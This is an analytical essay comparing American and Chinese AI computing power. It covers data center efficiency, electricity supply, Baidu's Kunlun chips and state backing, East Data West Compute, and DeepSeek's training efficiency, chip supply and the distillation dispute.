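Low efficiency also makes construction more expensive. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a 400-megawatt data center, without the computers, costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. But a Chinese site with Horinger's efficiency would need about 1,000 megawatts to match the computing power of 400 megawatts at Colossus 2. At the Chinese price, that would cost $6 billion, which is $2 billion more than the American site.

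Epoch AI's cost estimates don't show which country builds more cheaply. The estimates for all five sites come to about $38 million per megawatt, including the computers, which suggests that Epoch AI applied the same rate to both countries.

### Whether electricity will decide the race

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union has in total. This averages 300 gigawatts a year, while all 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide need only about 20 gigawatts, including cooling. The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because two-thirds of the new capacity is due to be renewable, and wind and solar farms produce far less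 than their full capacity on average.

American data center developers often wait for power from the grid. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some from China.

OpenAI has warned that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI if this "electron gap" persists. Elon Musk predicts that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. The delays they complain about are real, though both build data centers and would benefit from faster permits.

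The reply is that a data center needs chips as well as power, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other:

Usable computing power = the smaller of (chips × speed per chip) and (IT power × computing power per megawatt)

Chips limit China's AI computing power far more than electricity does. If the roughly 2 million H100e in the country at the end of 2025 were as inefficient as Horinger's, they would need 4.2 gigawatts, or about 6 with cooling. Running at full power all year, they would use only 0.5% of China's electricity. The United States' roughly 14 million H100e, also running at full power all year, would use about 4% of American electricity, assuming the efficiency of Colossus 1 and 20% overhead.

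Matching Colossus 2 with 910Cs would take about 1.9 million chips, more than twice as many as Huawei had sold by March 2026. The power would be much easier to find, since supplying it for a year would take less than 0.4% of China's annual electricity generation.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, accepts this reply for now but expects electricity to become critical if China gets many more chips, either from its own factories or through looser American export rules. A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong forum discussion, thinks China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography while American companies run short of electricity.

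This could happen, but China would need a larger electricity advantage than its lead in total generation gives it. If both countries had as many of their present chips as they wanted and gave AI the same share of their electricity, they would have about the same amount of computing power. China would have 2.4 times as much electricity for AI but get only 0.4 times as much computing from each megawatt. To pull ahead, it would have to devote a larger share of its electricity to AI, keep expanding its supply faster or build more efficient chips. It could probably do the first two, given how little of its power AI uses today.

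Even Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Huawei makes chips with the computing power of 12 to 18 million H100s in one year, would not strain China's grid. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would need between 35 and 53 gigawatts, including cooling. Electricity would then matter mainly as a limit on how fast the United States could expand to stay ahead.

### How far power limits American construction in 2026

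Power delays have not stopped American companies from building very large sites. Colossus 2 had its first 278,000 H100e running in October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing began, although SpaceX's AI company, then called xAI, started with an existing building. Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to get its first 19,000 H100e running. At the level of single sites, the United States is ahead in power as well as in chips. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1,246 megawatts of IT power, more than seven times as much as Horinger.

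xAI built so quickly partly by avoiding the grid. It installed natural gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. In April 2026, the civil rights organization NAACP and two environmental law groups sued over turbines they said had no permits. The groups believed there were 33, the state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects and data centers, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

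On-site generation lets developers build before the grid is ready, but it brings legal risks and makes them dependent on the supply of turbines. Smaller companies may have more trouble financing it. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast because data center capacity was late, but this is weaker evidence of a power shortage, since data centers can be late for reasons other than their power connection.

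Finished sites give incomplete evidence because they exclude projects that developers delayed or abandoned for lack of power. The evidence for 2026 suggests that power affects where American companies build, how much they pay and how long they wait, but does not yet limit how much they can build overall. Larger projects will soon test whether this remains true. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, nearly twice the present size of Colossus 2, and four other American sites to exceed 1,500 megawatts by then.

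## Baidu and what it means to be a national champion

A national champion is a company that a government backs as its country's leader in a strategic industry. In 2017 Baidu, which owns China's best-known search engine, became one of the first Chinese champions in AI. It now designs its own AI chips and sells them to state-owned companies, but its capital spending is less than a fortieth of what Microsoft spends on AI.

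### The national team

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That November the Ministry of Science and Technology gave four companies a field each. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech recognition. Each was supposed to build an "open innovation platform", a set of tools that other companies could use. The group became known as the "national team". The ministry added SenseTime, a computer vision company, in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019.

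The label gave a company official recognition, which helps in China when it needs permits, public contracts or bank loans. It did not come with chips or an exclusive right to the field. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, but the service competes with companies that never held the label, such as Pony.ai and WeRide. The label also did not protect its holders from the government. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, which held the label too, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position.

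The fields chosen in 2017 were all uses of AI. Computing hardware joined the list only in 2019, when Huawei was given responsibility for "basic software and hardware". American export controls have since made chips the scarcest input, and government support has moved towards companies that can design or make them. Baidu is unusual among the original four because it started designing chips before it needed its own.

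### An early lead and a smaller place now

Baidu opened a deep learning institute in 2013 and hired Andrew Ng, a well-known American AI researcher, the following year. In 2017 a Baidu team led by Joel Hestness trained models for translation, language, images and speech on growing amounts of data and found that the models' errors fell predictably. Similar findings later persuaded other developers to spend billions on compute. In March 2023 Baidu released its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, before any other large Chinese technology company released one.

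Baidu has since lost that lead. When Chan described China's advances in model design to Congress, his examples came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Baidu still releases models regularly, including the 280-billion-parameter ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview in November 2026. Its *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports that in December 2025 ERNIE's assistant had 202 million monthly users and the company's main app had 679 million. By September 2026 the main app had 604 million, 11% fewer.

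Renting out computing power is now the growing part of Baidu's AI business. Its AI cloud infrastructure brought in 8.2 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, 94% more than a year earlier, and revenue from rented AI chips nearly tripled, according to Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). AI application revenue was flat, and AI-based advertising revenue fell 15%. Google Cloud's revenue that quarter was about 25 times Baidu's AI cloud revenue.

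Baidu's customers seem to be committing for longer. Its three largest renters of AI chips all renewed with multi-year contracts in 2026, one of them for a term six times as long as its previous one, according to a sponsored article on Caixin's website. Sponsored articles are promotional, but this claim is consistent with the growth in Baidu's reported revenue from renting out AI chips and with the general shortage of chips in China.

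### Who makes the Kunlun chips

Baidu's Kunlun chips come from Kunlunxin, a subsidiary that started in 2012 as an internal unit. Samsung made the first Kunlun with a 14-nanometre process, as Evertiq's *Baidu and Samsung Electronics collaborate on production of AI chip* reported before mass production began in 2020. The current P800 can do 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 128 trillion for the second generation. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) describes it as comparable to Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020.

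In April 2025 Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 P800s. If the chip doubles its speed in 8-bit mode, as the A100 does, each is worth about 0.35 H100e and the cluster about 10,500 H100e, an eighth of the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could repeat the training of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B in about two weeks, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly four years. Baidu mostly uses the P800 for work other than training. The chip handles "the vast majority" of the company's inference, according to *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year* (Liu, 2025).

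The source of the P800s is harder to establish. The Financial Times (2025) reported that in 2024 Samsung sold Kunlunxin more than three years' supply of logic dies, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. The sale is puzzling because American rules also cover foreign factories that use American technology, and the P800's rated speed gives it a TPP of 5,520 (345 × 16), above the 4,800 limit. One possible explanation is that Samsung was delivering bare dies and had to rely on Kunlunxin's description of the finished chip.

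The Biden administration addressed that weakness days before it left office in January 2025, with a rule on chip manufacturers (CSIS, *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*). Manufacturers now had to presume that an advanced processor was restricted unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for it. Samsung stopped packaging Kunlun chips on January 22, a week after the rule came out, according to Akihabara News' *Samsung Halts Supply of AI Chips to Baidu*. Akihabara News is a minor outlet, but physical evidence fits its account. TechInsights took P800 cards apart and found two interchangeable packages, one from Samsung and one made in China (*Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, 2026). Kunlunxin may have moved the packaging to China and kept using Samsung's dies.

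A stock of that size may not last three years. Kunlunxin's revenue was about 2 billion yuan in 2024, and the company expected more than 3.5 billion in 2025, according to The Standard's *Baidu's Kunlunxin valued at close to 23 billion eyes Hong Kong IPO*. If its use of dies grew 1.75-fold a year along with revenue, three years' supply at the 2024 rate would have run out around May 2026. The stock would last longer if Samsung and Kunlunxin had allowed for growth when they agreed on the amount.

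Kunlunxin has no equally good replacement. Baidu had hoped to use Samsung's 2-nanometre process, but those talks stalled after President Trump took office, according to TrendForce's *Samsung-Baidu 2nm Chip Deal Reportedly Stalls Amid U.S.-China Tensions* (2025). The remaining option is SMIC, where TrendForce lists Kunlunxin as one of at least seven chip designers that depend on the same process. Huawei and Cambricon are also competing for that capacity, and Cambricon alone plans to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory that limits Huawei also affects the others.

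In November 2025 Baidu announced the Kunlun M100 for 2026 and the more powerful M300 for 2027. It gave a five-year plan but did not name a manufacturer, as Chen and Wang noted in *Samsung vanishes from Baidu's AI chip roadmap amid rising geopolitical tensions*. A year later Baidu was still tuning its newest ERNIE model for the P800, which suggests that the M100 had not yet replaced the older chip in large numbers. Baidu's next big system, which links 1,024 chips, is due for commercial use in 2027.

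### What Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent spend

Baidu's capital spending rose 48% in 2025 to 12.1 billion yuan ($1.73 billion). The table compares it with Alibaba's spending on AI and cloud infrastructure, Tencent's total capital spending and Microsoft's spending on AI. Microsoft's revenue is for the year to June 2025. The periods and definitions differ slightly, but the gaps between the companies are much larger.

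| Company | Period | Capital spending | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 2025 | $1.73 billion | $18.5 billion | 9% |
| Tencent | 2025 | about $11 billion | about $108 billion | 11% |
| Alibaba | Year to September 2025 | about $17 billion | about $145 billion | 12% |
| Microsoft | 2025 | about $80 billion | $282 billion | 28% |

Microsoft spent 46 times as much as Baidu. Its revenue is 15 times as large, and it invests three times as large a share of that revenue. If Baidu had invested the same share of its revenue as Microsoft, it would have spent about $5.2 billion, still less than half of Tencent's total.

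Baidu could have afforded to invest more. It had $42 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2025, against about $13 billion of loans, notes and convertible debt. In February 2026 its board approved buying back up to $5 billion of its shares by the end of 2028, nearly three times what it had invested in equipment in 2025. One reason for caution is that Baidu's operations used 3 billion yuan more cash than they generated in 2025, as its advertising business shrank.

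A shortage of good chips is probably another reason. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. Baidu has not given that explanation, but its spending fell by 42% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, just after Chinese officials had discouraged purchases from Nvidia.

Baidu also wrote off 16.2 billion yuan of assets in the third quarter of 2025, more than its capital spending for the whole year. Managers said they were retiring older assets that no longer met their efficiency requirements, according to StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Baidu's finance chief put the company's total investment in AI since the launch of ERNIE at more than 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), according to iTiger's *Baidu Q3 Earnings Call*. Capital spending in 2024 and 2025 came to only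 20 billion yuan, so most of the larger figure must be research, salaries and other running costs, which makes it a poor guide to how many chips Baidu has.

### What the state adds

The state helps Kunlunxin most by buying its chips. The Standard reports that the P800 has gone mainly to data centers built by state-owned companies and governments. China Mobile, the country's largest telephone company, has adopted Kunlun chips, according to DIGITIMES. The company directory AIFun lists China Mobile and the state-owned China Reform Fund as Kunlunxin shareholders, so a state-owned company can profit from its own chip orders.

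Official pressure also brings in private buyers. In September 2025 the government told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pause purchases from Nvidia during a security review, according to Invezz's *What Baidu's new chips reveal about China's strategy to counter Nvidia* (2025). The government also required new state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips. By mid-2026 Tencent was a Kunlunxin customer and ByteDance was reportedly considering becoming one, according to *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO* (杨, 2026). Tencent competes with Baidu in AI and would have had little reason to buy its chips if Nvidia's were freely available.

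Chinese-designed chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Brookings cites. That left about a fifth of the market for Kunlunxin, Cambricon and the other Chinese designers.

Investors expect this demand to last. In May 2026 Kunlunxin, in which Baidu held 57.67%, started preparing to list its shares in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong, at a valuation near HK$100 billion (about $13 billion), according to TrendForce's *Baidu Chip Unit Kunlunxin Reportedly Launches STAR Market IPO Process* (2026). A month later the reported target valuation was $50 billion, about 100 times the revenue it had expected for 2025. Some investors had to agree to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion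 Hong Kong IPO* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. If the report is right, part of Kunlunxin's future sales will reflect demand for its shares more than the quality of its chips.

Public money also reaches the companies that supply Kunlunxin. China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in its third round in 2024, mainly for chip factories, equipment and materials. A separate national venture capital fund of $138 billion covers robotics and other new technologies. The chip fund could help Baidu a great deal if it expands SMIC's capacity, but SMIC also makes chips for Kunlunxin's competitors.

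Several provinces, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, have offered data centers that use Chinese chips up to half off their electricity. At Horinger's efficiency and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 50% discount would save about $640 a year for each H100e. That is slightly less than the extra cost of running Huawei's chips instead of the newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, so even with the discount, Huawei's chips are no cheaper to run.

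### East Data, West Compute

The government's main programme for data centers, East Data, West Compute, started in February 2022. It aims to move computing from the crowded east coast to western regions with cheap land, cool weather and plentiful renewable power. The plan includes eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centers, including one at Horinger. Baidu has invested in the hubs in Ningxia, in the northwest, and around Hong Kong and Guangdong, according to *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for an Estonian think tank (Hanso, 2025).

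By June 2024 the hubs had attracted 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) in direct investment and more than 200 billion yuan (about $28 billion) in total. The total covers more than two years of spending by governments, state companies and private companies, and is about a third of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. The state's contribution to national computing power is therefore modest by American commercial standards.

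Much of the new capacity stood idle. The government wanted companies to fill 60% of data center racks, but a Beijing industry association found rates of 34–41% in three of the western clusters. The Horinger district, by contrast, reported 76%. Some local officials had built data centers to get subsidies, without a plan for finding customers. The low figures count racks of all kinds, so they don't show that 60% of China's AI chips were unused. An empty rack wastes building space and a power connection, but the scarce chips can still be used elsewhere.

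Distance is part of the problem. Renting a private one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan ($23,000) a month, and for some tasks the line makes up 75% of the total cost. Data from Qingyang, in Gansu province, travels west to Lanzhou before heading back towards the coast. Customers therefore use many western sites for storage, which needs less data traffic than computing.

These costs should matter much less for AI training. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, or about 144 terabytes at four bytes each. Sending that much text over the one-gigabit line would take 13 days and cost about 70,000 yuan ($10,000), a negligible part of the cost of a large training run. Training also doesn't require quick answers to users. The programme's western sites suit it well if they have enough of the right chips in one place.

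Many computing clusters are incompatible because different owners built them at different times with different hardware and software. Some programs written for AI chips end up at data centers that have only ordinary processors, where they cannot run. The industry association blames a lack of national technical standards. In Zhongwei, Ningxia, local officials now pay builders the subsidy only after they have found customers and installed equipment for them. That should prevent empty buildings, but it will not make existing clusters compatible.

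### Whether a government can pool its companies' chips

If a government could take control of its companies' chips, national totals would matter more than what any one developer owns. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities after it declares a mobilization. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist intelligence work but sets out no procedure for taking over a data center. Informal pressure may be more useful in peacetime, since companies paused their Nvidia orders in 2025 when told to.

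Using the chips together would be much harder than obtaining them. A pool would contain Kunluns, Ascends and several generations of Nvidia chips, spread over many sites. The chips could answer users' requests separately, but one large training run needs similar chips with fast links between them, and a government order cannot supply those links. East Data, West Compute was meant to create one national computing network, but after three years it still had no working system for assigning tasks across the country.

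The known cases in China involve cooperation or ordinary use, and there is no public case of the government seizing a company's AI chips. In 2021 Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, developed a 260-billion-parameter version of ERNIE, with the laboratory supplying Ascend chips and Baidu using its own Nvidia chips as well. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military university had tested a military AI system with ERNIE Bot. Baidu said it had no partnership with them, and its shares fell by more than 10%. The researchers apparently needed no special power over Baidu, because anyone could use the chatbot.

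Being on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" can be evidence that a company works with the Chinese state, but it is weak evidence that China's military uses the company's data centers, because the legal definition is broad enough to cover research projects with China's industry ministry. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025. In February 2026 it posted a version that included Baidu and Alibaba, but withdrew it the same day.

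The United States has comparable powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, has let presidents make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require reports on very large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He instead declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court. The dispute was about access to models, but a company whose chips the government wanted could also sue.

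In practice the American government buys most of the computing power it needs. Since December 2022 the Pentagon has had cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, worth up to $9 billion in total. That ceiling covers several years and is little more than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026.

In the clearest American case of pooling computing power, the White House, IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several national laboratories voluntarily offered supercomputer time for Covid-19 research in March 2020. The organizers matched each project with a suitable machine, so they never had to make the machines work as one. A government that wanted a single very large training run would do better to take over one big site than to combine many small ones. The United States would find that easier than China would, because the largest known American sites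 have several times as much computing power as the largest known Chinese ones.

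## DeepSeek: how far a developer can get with less computing power

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou founded by Liang Wenfeng, became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 came close to the best American models, although DeepSeek had far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google. Other Chinese developers have since come close with limited computing power too. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though the United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China and its largest known training run was at least 20 times the size of Alibaba's.

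Liang himself thinks chips matter. Ostrovsky reports that he said in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains everything needed to calculate V3's training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

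6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than half as much computation as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and about 1/150 as much as Grok 4. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. On those chips, the whole job would have taken 57 days.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
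| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is what renting the chips for the final training run would cost at a rate DeepSeek assumed, though it became famous as the price of a leading AI model. DeepSeek stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries and the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's 2022 price of $34,000 each would have cost about $70 million, not counting servers and a building.

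The excluded experiments probably cost more than the final run. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a final run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's total compute. If that was true of V3, the whole programme used at least $28 million worth of chip time.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an essay by a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the real cost much higher, closer to $1.6 billion. That matches SemiAnalysis's estimate of what DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had spent on all their servers, which could train many models. Repeating the training run with the finished method would therefore cost roughly $5.6 million, while the larger figure is closer to what DeepSeek needed to develop that method.

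### Where the savings came from

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most layers, a small routing function scores 256 experts for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores. One more expert processes every token. If all 671 billion parameters had been active for every token, training would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic.

That comparison overstates V3's savings, because a model with every parameter active would also have performed better. A more realistic comparison is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024 with all its parameters active. Training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 to 12 times as much as V3. DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed all other open models. Better data and five more months of progress in the field partly explain this result, but most of the difference in computation comes from V3's sparse design.

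If routing sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. After every training step, the system lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bonus affects only which experts process a token, not how much weight their outputs get.

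DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. Eight bits cover a narrow range of sizes, so if one number in a large table is unusually big, scaling the table to fit it can round many small numbers to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled small groups separately, 128 numbers at a time for the data passing through the model and 128 × 128 blocks for the parameters. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up 8-bit products, so it moved the running sums to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

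The H800's slow links were another obstacle. Sending tokens to experts on other servers took about as long as the arithmetic, so the chips could have spent half their time waiting. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips process one batch of text while sending another, and sent each token to at most four servers.

The run was about as fast per chip as a well-run 16-bit job on chips with full-speed links. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours of main training gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, which is 35% of the H800's 16-bit speed and 17% of its 8-bit speed. The 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling mostly made up for the H800's limits and for the difficulty of spreading the model over many servers. The price was low mainly because the training needed so little arithmetic.

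The last main saving is in the memory needed to answer users. As a model writes, it uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it stores in every layer for each earlier token. In a standard design with V3's dimensions, that would be 32,768 numbers per token and layer. V3 compresses them into 576, from which it can reconstruct what it needs. Over its 61 layers, at two bytes per number, V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token instead of 4 megabytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 400, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The practical advantage was smaller than this comparison suggests, because other developers had already found simpler ways to save memory. Qwen2.5-72B needs about 328 kilobytes per token, nearly five times as much as V3.

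### DeepSeek's chips in 2026

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, with official encouragement, but had gone back to Nvidia for training after persistent technical problems. It kept the Ascends for inference.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. It had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had also used Ascend chips for some of the training. That could mean the long main run, the later reinforcement learning, or both. Reinforcement learning suits Huawei's chips much better, because the model spends most of it generating practice answers.

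Liang provided more detail by accident. In July 2026 he answered investors' questions for about four hours during DeepSeek's first round of institutional fundraising, and a transcript leaked. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. By peak arithmetic speed, 16,000 Ascend 950s come to 3,200 B300e and the same number of 910Cs to nearly 4,900, so his ratio of four to one is reasonable. Cunningham finds that the right ratio depends on the task:

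| Task | Ascends needed to match one Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Storing and reading data in memory | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic and generating text | 3–5 |
| Training a leading model | 8–10 |

For a main training run, DeepSeek's Huawei chips would therefore be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. They are more useful for serving customers. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11–17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to V4 Flash, the smaller version of the model. From DeepSeek's revenue, Cunningham infers that its paying customers use 3–10 trillion a day. The chips could handle that demand and much of the reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that V4's main training took place on them.

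DeepSeek's model files suggest that it trained its recent models on Nvidia's export-controlled Blackwell chips. Before training starts, a program fills a model with random numbers whose exact values depend partly on the type of chip, and traces of them survive in the finished model. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue searched for the hardware that would reproduce these traces. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched the generation that includes the H800. He confirmed the match for V4 Flash on a real Blackwell chip. This identifies only the chips on which the models started out, but a developer has little reason to start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. It also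 doesn't prove smuggling, because Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells abroad until November 2026.

DeepSeek's projected computing power is equivalent to about 35,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or 88,000 H100s. The 16,000 Huawei chips would provide about a tenth of that. The total is a tenth of what Pilz and Khan project for ByteDance's Seed team and a twentieth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. With all of it running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, DeepSeek could repeat V3's training in a little over a day, but a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about five and a half months.

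Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, may already have trained a model on Chinese chips, which DeepSeek reportedly could not do. It announced that it had used more than 50,000 of them to train LongCat 2.0. Cunningham estimates that the run used about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3's, and considers the account technically plausible. Meituan said the chips had less memory than an H800, which suggests they were Huawei's old 910B or something similar. LongCat shows that a large training run on Chinese chips is possible, but its performance, well below that of the leading models, leaves open whether such a run is a good use of the chips.

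### How far behind Chinese models are

Ostrovsky reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI had found Chinese models trailing American ones by seven months on average. Freedom Frequency's November estimate of six to nine months is consistent with that. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months and cites export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

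Test score comparisons seem to show the opposite trend. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The state newspaper China Daily reported that it was around 3% by October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

The score differences and the lags in months can both be right. On a test where the best models already get most questions right, a 3% difference may represent many months of work, and the scores can't show how far ahead the leader is. Averages also hide differences between tasks. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents in mid-2026, while Brookings describes a clear American lead across a wide range of tests. The lag in months is the better measure for comparing models with compute, but the difference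 between seven months and nine is too small to show that the lag is growing.

### Methods that spread

A lag of seven to nine months is much shorter than the delay of about two years that separates the countries in compute. Better methods explain part of the difference, because they let a developer reach the same result with less arithmetic every year. If they spread immediately, a follower has to wait only until growth in compute and better methods together have made up for its smaller supply of chips:

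Lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. Efficiency gains are harder to measure, and the table uses an illustrative figure of threefold a year.

| American advantage in training compute | Lag from compute alone | Lag if better methods also spread at once |
|---|---|---|
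| 3.5-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 19 months | 11 months |
| 20-fold | 25 months | 14 months |

If a leading American developer has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates, shared methods are enough to explain a lag of about six months. The gap between training runs is larger. Cunningham roughly estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the best Chinese models of 2026, was trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of Grok 4's total from the year before. If the difference is 20-fold, something besides shared methods has to account for about half a year.

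There is good evidence that methods spread. DeepSeek published its designs, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* credits a culture of openness with spreading two of them, V3's compressed memory and GRPO, which reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. This replaces the second large model that developers often train to judge how promising each answer is. AI Futures Project says companies also learn a lot by using rivals' products, reading their papers and hiring their staff.

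But American developers can read DeepSeek's papers too, and apply its methods with ten times as many chips. Efficiency gains that everyone shares can shorten Chinese developers' lag but can't put them ahead. For a lasting advantage, they would need better methods that stay secret, and the evidence that they have such methods is weak. AI Futures Project cites comparisons in which Western models released at about the same time as R1 performed better for their price.

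### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to imitate them. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each are 2 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text V3 trained on. Distillation therefore takes very little compute, and the developer of the stronger model has already done the work of finding good answers.

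Companies routinely distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used an R1-series model to teach V3 to check and reconsider its reasoning. The dispute is over Chinese developers distilling American models without permission. In September 2026, US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts told Fortune such distillation was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap.

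Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation as well as tighten chip controls. It says Chinese rivals are using distillation to close the gap rapidly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic can see who uses its models, so it is well placed to detect distillation, though it has the same commercial interest here as in chip controls.

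Public evidence shows that distillation probably happened, but it doesn't show how much it helped. Some users found that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT when asked what it was. This could result from deliberate distillation or from training on ordinary web pages, which by then contained many ChatGPT conversations. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that he would expect a larger gap without distillation, but he gave no figure.

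Distillation also has limits. A student model needs a capable base before it can learn from a teacher model's reasoning, and training that base still takes a large run. Imitation doesn't easily explain a first-place result like GLM-5.2's either, though a developer could start from a distilled model and improve it through its own reinforcement learning.

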